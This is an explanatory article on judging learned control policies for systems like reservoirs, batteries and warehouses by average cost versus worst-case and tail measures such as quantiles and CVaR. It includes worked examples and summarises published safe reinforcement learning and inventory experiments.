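# Worst-case and average-case evaluation of learned control policies under rare, irregular conditions

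## What does it mean to judge a control policy by its average or by its worst case?

A control policy is a rule that takes the observed condition of a system and returns an action, such as how much water to release from a dam today, whether to charge a battery this hour, or when to run a chiller. A learned policy gets its parameters, often the weights of a neural network, from training rather than from an engineer. Engineers usually test such a policy in simulation and report its mean cost over a long run. That mean can be low even if costs are enormous in the few years with a drought, a price spike or a cluster of breakdowns. Worst-case evaluation focuses on those years, but "worst case" has several easily confused meanings.

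### A reservoir run by a neural network

A neural network could control a reservoir that supplies a town by setting the release once a day. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test problems for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a numerical reward), models a dam of this kind. The network's input, the *state*, consists of the water level, a moving average of past demand, and two numbers that encode the time of year. Its output, the *action*, is the amount of water to release. The reward favours releases that meet the day's demand and prevent overflow and shortage, and it penalises physically impossible releases and releases above demand. Reversing the reward's sign gives a *cost*, for which higher is worse.

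A *simulator* is a program that computes the next state from the current state, the action and random inputs outside the operator's control, such as rain. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) writes one out for a network of reservoirs. For a single reservoir with nothing upstream, the level $\ell$ changes from one step to the next by

$$\ell_{t+1} = \min\big(\ell_{\text{top}},\ \max(0,\ \ell_t + r_t - e_t - a_t - o_t)\big),$$

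where $r_t$ is rainfall, $e_t$ evaporation (proportional to the level), $a_t$ the release and $o_t$ the overflow.

A *rollout* is one simulated run of a fixed policy from a start state over a set horizon. A rollout of 36,500 days yields a hundred *simulated years*, each with its own total cost. These years are not independent, because each starts at the reservoir level where the previous one ended, so a dry year leaves the next one with a low reservoir. The starting level matters enough that *Quadratic approximate dynamic programming for scheduling water resources* (2020) plots annual cost, averaged over 105 simulated trials, against the initial level of the largest reservoir.

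### Learned, hand-written and optimised policies

Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, uses a grid-connected battery to show different ways of building a policy for the same system. A hand-written "buy low, sell high" rule might charge the battery when the price is below one threshold, discharge it when the price is above another, and otherwise do nothing. A policy computed by optimisation makes a new plan at every step. It treats forecasts of demand and wind over the next $H$ periods as exact, finds the cheapest schedule by linear programming, and carries out only the first decision. A neural-network policy does its heavy computation beforehand, during training. *A Deep Learning Approach to Renewable Capacity Installation under Jump Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to simulate many trajectories under the current network, average their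 costs, and adjust the weights to lower that average. The trained network then maps each state directly to an action.

These categories overlap. If an engineer tunes the two price thresholds on simulated runs, the rule also has fitted parameters, and Powell puts it in the same class as neural networks ("policy function approximations"). The policy in the water-scheduling study mentioned above is a hybrid that optimises each decision against a fitted quadratic approximation of future cost. With half-full storage, it cost 4% less than a myopic policy.

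The important property for bad years is how well one can predict a policy's actions by reading its rule. Anyone can work out what a two-threshold policy does at ten times the normal price. Powell urges caution with neural networks because they assume no structure, so they aren't guaranteed to follow even an obvious pattern, such as a drug dose that rises with the patient's weight. To learn how a network will run a nearly empty reservoir, one has to simulate that condition.

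### The long-run average and the annual cost distribution

The *long-run average cost* of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total cost divided by elapsed time, as the horizon grows. *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives the standard form:

$$J(\pi) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

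Here $c(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The limit exists and does not depend on the start state if the system is ergodic under the policy, which roughly means that it keeps passing through the same range of conditions wherever it started. A reservoir that refills from time to time behaves this way, unlike a plant that can break permanently.

Another way to compute the long-run average is to divide the system's history into cycles. If the system keeps returning to some state, such as a full reservoir, each return starts a new cycle. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows for rewards that the long-run average equals the expected total in one cycle divided by the cycle's expected length. A drought is one long cycle with large losses among many short cycles with small losses, and it affects the average only through its contribution to these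 two expectations.

The *annual cost distribution* is the probability distribution of one year's total cost $C$ under a fixed policy and a fixed simulator. Its *tail* is the high-cost end. Once the rollout has settled into a stable yearly pattern, the mean of this distribution equals the long-run average cost per year.

The annual cost distribution applies to one fixed policy, because a second training run with a different random seed produces a different network with a different distribution. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure variability across training runs separately from variability across rollouts of one trained policy. The annual cost distribution describes only the variability across rollouts.

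### Quantile and CVaR, worked by hand

Suppose ten simulated years cost, in millions, 6, 5, 8, 4, 40, 7, 5, 12, 6 and 7. Treat them for the moment as the whole distribution, each with probability one tenth. Sorted, they are

4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 12, 40.

They sum to 100, so the mean is 10. Eight of the ten years cost less than that.

The *quantile* at level $p$, which finance calls *value at risk* or VaR, is the smallest cost that at least a share $p$ of years does not exceed:

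$$q_p = \min\{c : P(C \le c) \ge p\}.$$

The 50% quantile is therefore 6, the 80% quantile 8 and the 90% quantile 12. If the costliest year cost 400 instead of 40, the mean would rise to 46 and all three quantiles would stay the same. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) make this complaint about financial risk reports, where value at risk gives the minimum loss in the worst cases but does not reflect how serious the losses beyond it are.

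*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst stated share of years. Acerbi and Tasche call it expected shortfall. With $\alpha$ for that share and $F_C^{-1}$ for the quantile function, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du.$$

In a sample, CVaR is the average cost of the costliest years. The CVaR of the worst 10% is 40, and the CVaR of the worst 20% is (40 + 12)/2 = 26. The worst 25% covers two and a half years, so the third-costliest year counts half, and the CVaR is (40 + 12 + 4)/2.5 = 22.4. The CVaR of the worst 100% is the mean. If the costliest year cost 400, the CVaR of the worst 20% would rise from 26 to 206.

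A popular shortcut defines CVaR as the mean of all years at or above the quantile. With the 80% quantile of 8 it picks out three years (8, 12 and 40), or 30% of the sample, and returns 20 instead of 26. Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides, warns that the shortcut fails for discrete distributions, and a finite list of simulated years is always discrete. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, developed an approach that avoids the problem, and the tutorial *stochastic risk measures* quotes their formula, which in the present notation reads

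$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\, 0)\big]\right\}.$$

At $z = 8$ only the two costliest years exceed $z$, by 4 and by 32. The expected excess is 3.6, so the formula gives 8 + 3.6/0.2 = 26, which is the mean cost of those two years. Because the formula needs no sorting, it is also convenient for optimisation.

CVaR has a further advantage for anyone who operates several sites, because the CVaR of their combined cost never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. Quantiles lack this property. Suppose two heating plants fail independently, each with an 8% chance per year of a failure costing 100 and no cost otherwise. The 90% quantile is zero for each plant, but the chance that at least one fails is about 15%, so the 90% quantile of the combined cost is 100. The CVaR of the worst 10% is 80 for each plant and about 106 for the pair, which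 is less than the sum of 160. Acerbi and Tasche treat this property, called sub-additivity, as something any sensible risk measure must have.

Papers use different conventions for the CVaR level. Tetteh and Fleming write 0.1 for the worst 10% of episodes. The tutorial on risk measures writes 0.9 for the same thing, so 0.95 or "95%" in that style means the worst 5%. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use an estimator in which level 0 is the plain mean and level 0.1 drops only the best tenth of the outcomes. For the ten years above, "CVaR at 0.1" is 40 million under Tetteh and Fleming's convention and 10.7 million under Singh and colleagues'. Bad years are also at the low end of the distribution in papers that use rewards, but at the high end in papers that use costs. Spelling out "CVaR of the worst 10%" is safer.

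### Four meanings of "worst case"

The most literal meaning of "worst case" is the cost of the worst simulated year in a sample, which is 40 million in the example. This number depends on how long the simulation ran, because adding ninety more years can raise the maximum but never lower it. Which year counts as worst also depends on the policy, since the costliest year for the network may be an ordinary one for the hand-written rule.

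A tail statistic, such as a quantile or CVaR, describes the distribution rather than a particular year. Its estimate converges to a fixed value as the sample grows, though slowly when the tail covers a small share of years. As that share shrinks towards zero, the statistic approaches the highest cost the simulator can produce, a criterion that Petrik calls "simple but inflexible and overly conservative".

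In robust control, "worst case" usually means the worst member of a set of scenarios or models. An evaluator who doubts the inflow model chooses a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible ones and reports the policy's highest cost over the set, $\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_P(\pi)$. The evaluator does not need to assign probabilities to the models. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* uses the corresponding criterion for rewards, the lowest long-run average over a set of transition models, and *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how much data it takes to optimise such a criterion.

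The robust average cost is still an average, taken under the least favorable model in the set. Suppose the policy costs 10 million a year on average under the historical inflow model and 14 million under a drier one. Its robust average cost is 14 million, far below the 40 million of its worst simulated year. A policy can therefore score well on this criterion and still have terrible years under every model in the set. Tail statistics and sets of models address different kinds of uncertainty, which Petrik illustrates with a farmer choosing pesticides, where one episode is one year. The weather is random even for someone with a perfect model (aleatory uncertainty), and tail statistics address this randomness. The farmer also does not know how the pests will respond to the pesticide (epistemic uncertainty), which is what sets of models address.

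"Worst case" can also mean a scenario found by deliberate search. An algorithm varies inflows, prices and equipment failures within stated limits to find the combination that costs this particular policy the most. It might find a sequence that costs 95 million. The search does not show how often such a sequence would occur, and unless it was exhaustive, a worse one may exist within the same limits.

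So a single policy can have a "worst case" of 40, 26, 14 or 95 million without any error in the arithmetic.

### Rare and irregular conditions

A condition is *rare* if it occurs only a few times in a simulated century. A drought that affects 2% of years, for example, occurs about twice. A rare condition, such as an unusually wet spring, may do no harm.

A condition is *irregular* if it has no fixed season, length or form. The summer peak in water demand is severe but regular, and since the state in *Gym4ReaL* includes the time of year, a network can learn to store water for it. A drought can begin in any month and last for one summer or several years, with or without high demand. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016) tested its policies on the record for 1994–2004, in which the years 1999 to 2001 were all very dry. The state in *Gym4ReaL* does not include past inflow,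 so a network receives the same input in the first week of such a drought as in an ordinary dry week if the water level, demand and date are the same.

A simulator can make some conditions effectively impossible rather than merely rare. The reservoir model from *Model-Driven Policy Optimization* draws each step's rainfall as the absolute value of a normal random number with mean zero and a fixed spread. If the steps are days and the draws are independent, a year's total rainfall varies by only about 4% around its mean, because wet and dry days cancel out. A year with half the normal rain is then more than twelve standard deviations below the mean, and no feasible number of rollouts will contain one. The model is adequate for testing an optimisation method, but it leaves out the persistence of real droughts.

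Replaying historical data has a similar limit. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) trains a cooling-plant policy on fifty year-long episodes. Because only one year of data was available, every episode has the same demand and prices, and only the initial charge of the thermal store varies. The evaluation runs the policy once over that same year. A heat wave missing from the record therefore has probability zero in both training and evaluation, even if heat waves are common in the plant's city.

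Designers can widen the range by varying the simulator's parameters from rollout to rollout without revealing them to the policy. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) recommends this because a policy trained at one fixed parameter value can specialise to it. The range is still limited to what the designer thought to include. To test a drought outside that range, the evaluator has to add the dry years to the inflow record by hand and run the policy through them. This is a *stress test*, which evaluates a policy under chosen harsh conditions without estimating how often they occur.

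## How can a good average hide bad years?

A mean combines how often bad years occur with how much they cost, so small savings in many ordinary years can offset one terrible year. Suppose two policies run the same reservoir through the same simulated century, which contains one severe drought year. Policy A keeps little water in reserve. It costs 100 in each of the 99 ordinary years and 1,100 in the drought year. Policy B keeps more water in reserve. It costs 110 in each ordinary year and 150 in the drought year.

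| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Total over the century | 11,000 | 11,040 |
| Mean annual cost | 110 | 110.4 |
| Worst year | 1,100 | 150 |
| 90% quantile | 100 | 110 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 200 | 114 |

A has the lower mean cost by 0.4, although its cost in the worst year is over seven times B's. A also has the lower 90% quantile. The drought lies beyond that quantile, so the quantile is just the cost of an ordinary year under each policy. The CVaR of the worst 10% averages the drought with nine ordinary years, which gives (1,100 + 9 × 100)/10 = 200 for A and (150 + 9 × 110)/10 = 114 for B. For the worst $k$ years of the hundred, the CVaR is $100 + 1000/k$ for A and $110 + 40/k$ for B, so B's is lower whenever $k$ is below 96.

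Some measures of spread also miss the drought. Chan and colleagues use the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because outliers hardly affect it. Here it is zero for both policies. Chan and colleagues also report CVaR because the interquartile range can miss rare bad outcomes. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses both measures.

Expected cost is a *risk-neutral* criterion, which *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) defines as insensitive to how outcomes spread around the mean. This insensitivity applies to unusually good outcomes too. Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two policies with the same mean reward can differ greatly in their chance of a rare, very good run.

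### Why a longer simulation does not help

Suppose a drought strikes each year with a probability of 1%, independently of other years. If $K_n$ is the number of droughts in $n$ simulated years, A's average cost is

$$\bar{C}_n = 100 + 1000\,\frac{K_n}{n}.$$

As $n$ grows, $K_n/n$ approaches 0.01 and the average approaches 110. A simulation of 10,000 years contains about 100 droughts, each as costly as before, and about 9,900 ordinary years. Simulating more years reduces the random error in the average but doesn't change the share of bad years.

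The later a drought occurs in a simulation, the less it shows on a plot of the running average. A drought in year 10 raises the average by about 100, one in year 100 by about 10, and one in year 10,000 by about 0.1, though the town suffers the same shortage each time. A long simulation is still useful if the evaluator keeps each year's cost, because it contains more droughts to examine.

Tail statistics are also diluted if the bad condition makes up only a small part of the tail. If the drought came once in a thousand years, the worst 10% would contain one drought and 99 ordinary years. The CVaR would be 110 for A and 110.4 for B, so A would score better on this measure too. The two learned policies for hedging financial risk in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) show a similar effect. In a general sample of markets, their mean errors are nearly indistinguishable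 and their upper-tail statistics are similar, but one does better in a sample restricted to extreme markets.

### Averages over days, rollouts and training runs

An average over time steps hides clustering. Suppose A's extra 1,000 comes from twenty days of severe shortage in one summer, at 50 each. If those days were instead spread over twenty different years, the worst year's cost would be 150 rather than 1,100. The mean would still be 110 a year, and the distribution of daily costs would be exactly the same, including its quantiles and CVaR, so daily statistics alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

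Averaging costs within a rollout hides its bad years. If each rollout lasts a century and the evaluator records only its average annual cost, the CVaR of the worst 10% of rollouts is about 130 for A, compared with 200 for the worst 10% of years. The figure is lower because even an unlucky century consists mostly of ordinary years. Short rollouts can also hide bad years. If every rollout lasts one year and starts with a full reservoir, the evaluation never includes a second drought year that begins with an empty reservoir. A CVaR across rollouts is therefore hard to interpret without the rollout's length and starting state.

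An average over training runs can hide a bad network. Suppose ten random seeds produce ten networks, and the operator will install one of them. Nine have a drought cost of 150 and one has a drought cost of 1,100. The average is 245, which is not the cost of any of the networks, and the median is 150, which is unaffected by the bad one. To catch this, Chan and colleagues apply CVaR to the final performance of all training runs. In their tests, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

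### Why training produces policies like A

Most training minimises expected cost, which weights each condition by its probability. If droughts occur in 1% of years, a change to the network's parameters that lowers the cost by 1.1 in every ordinary year and raises it by 100 in every drought lowers the expected cost by about 0.09, so a perfect optimiser would make that change. Training would then have minimised its objective correctly, and only a different objective would change the result.

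Separately, scarce data may prevent training from finding even the policy with the lowest expected cost. If the training data include very few or no examples of a nearly empty reservoir, the network still returns an action for one, but that action depends mostly on parameters fitted to fuller reservoirs.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyze how rarity affects gradient-based training, which uses a batch of simulated runs to estimate how expected performance would change with each parameter. Each run contributes one noisy number per parameter. If the contributions of ordinary runs average to zero, only a rare share $\rho$ of runs carries information, and setting the ordinary contributions to zero would not change the expected estimate. Liu and Feng prove that, in that case, keeping them multiplies the variance by at least $1/\rho$, which is at least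 a hundredfold for a condition found in 1% of runs.

The proof also assumes that a contribution's size does not depend on whether the run is rare. They find this most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. For a reservoir, though, the ordinary contributions average to zero only later, once the policy runs ordinary years well, so the factor of a hundred is a rough guide. They add that the rare set must include near misses as well as crashes, since the estimate requires both penalties and successes. For a reservoir, the near misses would be droughts that the policy got through.

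Experiments with simulated robots separate the effect of having little data on rare events from the effect of their low weight in the average. In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) gave a two-legged running robot a target speed of 2 in 98% of runs and a target of 4, with a large bonus, in the other 2%. Standard training produced a policy that ignored the rare target. In another test, a four-legged robot had a 5% chance of damage, with a large penalty, whenever it exceeded a speed of 2. Under standard training it learned to run faster than 2, and its expected return dropped sharply after about 750 iterations. Both policies had poor average returns, even though they were trained to maximise the average.

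Paul and colleagues also tried computing the gradient from every condition at every iteration, weighted by its true probability, so that the rare event was never missing from the data. This beat standard training in both robot tests but did worse than their method, which makes the rare event more common during training. Giving the rare event a low weight thus seems to slow learning even when data are plentiful. For the four-legged robot, fixing the damage probability anywhere between 30% and 70% eventually gave an equally good policy.

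The problem also depends on the training method. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) studied a task in which an agent must find a willing partner and can receive at most one rare reward per run. Gradient methods performed worse as the reward became rarer, while an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their scores, was unaffected. But an evolution strategy still scores policies on simulated years, so a drought that never occurs in those years cannot influence the result.

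A limit on expected cost does not prevent bad years either. Policy A meets an average budget of 115 a year, even though its cost in a drought year is nearly ten times that. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) criticise such limits for guaranteeing compliance only on average. Their algorithm constrains a high quantile of the cost and replays extreme samples more often during training.

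Training directly on the tail wastes data and can stop the agent from learning. The usual CVaR method simulates a batch of runs and learns only from the worst share, so at 10% it discards nine runs in ten, as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes. In a maze experiment in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent could reach its target by a short path through a guarded zone or by a long safe path. After about ten iterations, the worst 5% of runs in most batches were all runs in which the agent avoided the guarded zone but never reached the target. These runs had identical scores, so they gave no direction for improvement. The same batches included successful runs along the safe path, but the method had discarded them, a failure known as "blindness to success".

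### The case for the mean

Policy A may still be the right choice if the costs are sums of money that add up over the years and the operator can pay 1,100 in a drought without lasting harm. The total bill is then what matters, and A's is 40 lower per century. A's mean already includes the drought loss, at 1% of 1,000, or 10 a year, so an extra penalty would count that loss twice.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* supports this argument for cases where gains and losses add up, because maximising expected value then also maximises the growth of wealth over time. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, considers the expectation sufficient for most applications, and natural where a policy runs many times and its good and bad runs average out. A company that runs a hundred reservoirs with policy A gets this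 averaging within a single year if droughts strike the sites independently. The standard deviation of its annual bill is then about 9% of the mean, compared with about 90% for one reservoir.

Choosing policies by CVaR can also lead to too much caution. Suppose policy B cost 130 in ordinary years instead of 110. It would still have the lower CVaR for the worst 10%, at 132 against 200, but the operator would pay an extra 2,970 over the ordinary years of a century to save 950 in the drought. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR that explains why. The CVaR of the worst 10% is the highest mean one can obtain by raising the probability of any outcome up to tenfold. For these policies, it equals the mean cost if the drought came every ten years. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) use this equivalence in *ACREL* to train policies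 against an adversary that can make bad transitions more likely within a fixed budget. They acknowledge that the resulting policies give up expected performance to avoid catastrophes. Whether an extra average cost of 0.4 a year, or 20, is justified depends on who would bear the catastrophe.

For public projects, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that the price should be close to zero. If a government spreads a project's gains and losses over enough taxpayers, each person's share of the risk becomes negligible. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes their conclusion that the government should therefore "ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments". If one unit of cost is a thousand dollars, A's drought costs an extra million dollars, or ten dollars per person in a town of 100,000.

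### Where the case fails

The theorem holds only if each person's share shrinks towards zero and the project's returns are independent of people's other income. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, find both conditions doubtful for infrastructure, whose returns often rise and fall with national income and whose losses may fall on a small group. If fifty farms bear the extra million dollars, each loses 20,000 dollars in a year when the drought has probably hurt its harvest too. Pooling across sites similarly fails if one drought hits all hundred of the company's reservoirs, because the company's bill is then ten times the mean.

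The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a handbook for appraising public projects, treats expected value as the minimum standard and then corrects it for risk. For a small risk with variance $\sigma^2$ and a payer with income $Y$, the correction is roughly

$$\text{risk premium} \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2Y},$$

where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk and estimates of it are often between 1 and 1.5. The variance of annual cost is 9,900 for A and 16 for B. With $\eta = 1$, the correction cancels A's advantage of 0.4 when the payer's income is about 12,400, or eleven times A's cost in the drought. A richer payer should choose A and a poorer one B, and the dividing line rises if the payer's income also falls in a drought.

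The OECD handbook applies the same reasoning to a farmer's flood defences. They lose 10 a year on average, but their benefit comes during a flood, when the farmer's income is low, so they become worthwhile once $\eta$ reaches about 0.9.

This formula no longer applies once the operator is ruined. Suppose a small water company goes bankrupt if it has to pay 1,100. Under policy A, it has about a 40% chance of going bankrupt within fifty years, and if it does, it never collects the savings from later years. The mean of 110 is correct as an average over many such companies in one year, but each company goes through only one sequence of years. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* distinguishes averaging over parallel worlds from averaging over time. The two averages also differ when losses compound. *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle* gives the growth rate over time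 as $\mu - \sigma^2/2$, where $\mu$ is the growth rate of the average and $\sigma$ is the volatility. With $\mu$ at 5% and $\sigma$ at 40%, the average grows by 5% a year while a typical company shrinks by 3%.

Irreversible damage can disappear from the long-run average. If a drought destroys a fishery at a one-off cost of a million, the average cost over $T$ years rises by a million divided by $T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows. If the loss instead costs a fixed amount every year from then on, the long-run average is the same whether the policy destroys the fishery in year 10 or year 500.

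If the simulator's penalty is proportional to the shortage, it doesn't account for **thresholds** beyond which shortages become much more harmful. A 1% shortage in each of sixty years then adds up to the same penalty as a 60% shortage in one year, though residents would barely notice the small shortages and the large one could leave a hospital without water.

Defenders of the mean reasonably reply that if ruin, lost fisheries and dry hospitals matter, the designer should include them in the cost at their true value, over a stated horizon, and minimise the mean of that cost. But the true value is hard to know. If A's drought year really cost 1,141 instead of 1,100, B would have the lower mean, so understating the penalty by less than 4% is enough to reverse the ranking.

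Choosing a very large penalty can spoil training. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, trained a simulated car to make turns and merges with a penalty of 50 for a collision and a reward of zero for never completing the manoeuvre. When they raised the penalty to 1,000, the car often did not attempt the manoeuvre. Under their reward formula, a manoeuvre of fifty time steps earns about 28, so with a penalty of 50 an attempt is worthwhile if the chance of a collision is below 36%. With a penalty of 1,000, the chance has to be below 3%, and a car that is still learning to drive will usually collide more often than that.

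The mean may also be wrong, because too few bad years went into it. A is cheaper on average only if the drought comes less often than once in 96 years, and inflow records of ordinary length are too short to distinguish a one-in-100 drought from a one-in-90 drought. Even with the right probability, more than a third of simulated centuries have no drought, which makes A look cheaper by 10 a year. In a century with two droughts, B looks cheaper by about 9 a year. To estimate the true difference of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.2, an evaluator would need about 230,000 simulated years, even if both policies faced the same weather. But one simulated drought is enough to show that A costs 950 more than B in it.

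## Do learned policies that look good on average fail in the tail?

The invented policies A and B show that a policy with a low mean can still have a disastrous year, but not how often training produces a policy like A. Experiments have found some clear cases of such policies. They have also found learned policies whose worst runs are only mildly bad, and many with a terrible tail whose mean was already bad enough to serve as a warning.

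### Safety budgets and the worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms for "safe" reinforcement learning on three navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot earns reward for reaching targets and incurs a cost for safety violations such as entering a hazard. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. The total reward, or *return*, measures how well the robot performs the task.

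All five algorithms try to keep the mean episode cost within the budget. Three of them use a *Lagrangian* penalty, which means that they maximise

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the mean return, $J_C$ the mean cost and $d$ the budget. They raise the penalty weight $\lambda$ when the mean cost exceeds $d$. Because $\lambda$ responds only to the mean, the penalty does not depend on how the cost is spread across episodes.

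Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes with new random layouts, so the CVaR of the worst 10% is the mean cost of the ten highest-cost episodes. The table gives averages over one to four training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | CVaR of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
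| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

All nine combinations exceeded the budget in the tail, by factors of 4.4 to 18.2, but eight also exceeded it on average. Only CPO on PointGoal1 met the budget on average but not in the tail, and with a return of 2.9 it barely did the task. A later comparison on eight tasks produced two more such cases, both on PointPush1 with returns near zero. So in these experiments, every policy that met the budget on average but exceeded it in the tail also did its task poorly.

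These results show that mean cost alone cannot distinguish a policy with rare, severe violations from one with frequent, smaller ones. SAC-Lagrangian has nearly the same mean cost on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, but its CVaR is almost four times higher on PointGoal2. There, the ten costliest episodes contribute about 45 of the mean of 51, and the other ninety cost only about 6 each. On PointGoal1, the other ninety cost about 40 each, so the policy routinely exceeds the budget.

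An average over the worst 10% can also dilute the effect of a much rarer disaster, as with the once-in-a-thousand-years drought. Ten episodes are also a small sample for estimating a tail.

### When the tail came within budget

Tetteh and Fleming also looked for policies that met the budget in the tail with a return close to that of a riskier policy, and found some in *locomotion* tasks, where a simulated body moves forward and incurs one unit of cost for each step above a speed limit. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3,146 and a CVaR of 581. Their own algorithm, OQ-SAC, had a CVaR of zero and a return of 2,868, which is 9% lower. OQ-SAC trains a network to predict 16 quantiles of future cost for each state and action, and penalises the policy for the average of the highest four. It met the tail budget in every training run on three of the four locomotion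 tasks, and in four of five runs on the other.

In these tasks, a strict enough limit on mean cost could also control the tail. A variant that averaged all 16 quantiles instead of focusing on the highest, and so penalised expected cost, also met the tail budget in every run on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. On one of them, Hopper, its mean return was higher than the full algorithm's (1,246 against 877). Ordinary Lagrangian methods also produced some policies with safe tails when the target for mean cost was 5 or 10 instead of 25, though with only one training run per setting.

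Tetteh and Fleming tested four families of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks, and none worked. One family gave the policy its remaining budget as an input, and another tied the penalty to the CVaR of recent episodes. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero while the CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130, so a robot can evidently stop reaching its targets and still run into hazards.

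The researchers argue that tail control requires a policy that can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high-return. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC always stayed within budget on HalfCheetah and earned high returns. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes met both conditions. If such episodes are that rare, a heavier penalty mostly lowers returns.

This evidence is only a correlation, because every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation. The robot also has more control in the locomotion tasks, where it can always slow down to stay under the speed limit, than in the navigation tasks, where it cannot choose where the hazards are. A reservoir in a drought is probably closer to the navigation tasks in this respect, since the operator cannot choose the inflow.

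An experiment that varied the number of hazards shows why the share of safe episodes cannot replace CVaR. With two hazards, the policy stayed within budget in 94% of episodes but had a CVaR of 116. CVaR here is the average of the worst ten episodes, so the six unsafe ones must have averaged at least 177, or seven times the budget. The experiment used one training run per setting, and its results did not rise steadily with the number of hazards, so it provides little evidence of how hazards affect the tail in general.

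### The cheapest policy and the costliest year in warehouse networks

*Fully dynamic reorder policies with deep reinforcement learning for multi-echelon inventory management* (Hammler, Riesterer and Braun, 2023) compares learned policies with a simple rule more directly, in simulated networks where a factory supplies distribution warehouses, which in turn supply retail warehouses. Every day, a learned policy sets a reorder point and an order quantity for each warehouse based on current stock and open orders. The simple rule keeps both values fixed for each warehouse, and an optimiser chooses them by simulation. Costs come from holding stock, ordering, running out and exceeding capacity.

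Hammler and colleagues trained each of four learning algorithms five times on each of five networks. They kept the policy with the lowest mean cost over 200 simulated years, then ran it for 1,000 years and recorded its mean cost and its cost in the worst year. The table shows these costs, in thousands of cost units, for two of the four algorithms and the static rule. "1 × 5" means one distribution warehouse supplying five retail warehouses.

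| Network | PPO mean | PPO worst year | TD3 mean | TD3 worst year | Static mean | Static worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 × 5 | 4.3 | 37 | 4.8 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 × 11 | 14 | 16 | 7.2 | 15 | 750 | 790 |
| 2 × 2 | 7.8 | 32 | 7.5 | 180 | 1,700 | 1,900 |
| 4 × 2 | 20 | 44 | 18 | 24 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

The results on the 1 × 5 network are a real counterpart to the example of policies A and B. PPO has the lowest mean cost of the five methods and the highest worst-year cost. It costs about 4% less than the static rule on average, but its worst year costs nearly six times as much.

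TD3 on the 2 × 2 network is more extreme, with a worst year that cost 24 times the yearly mean. A2C, a third learning algorithm, had almost the same mean on that network (7,100, against 7,500 for TD3), but its worst year cost 30,000. Averaged over 1,000 years, TD3's worst year adds only 180 to its mean. If such a year comes once in a thousand, the 200 years that Hammler and colleagues used to select the policy had only about an 18% chance of including one.

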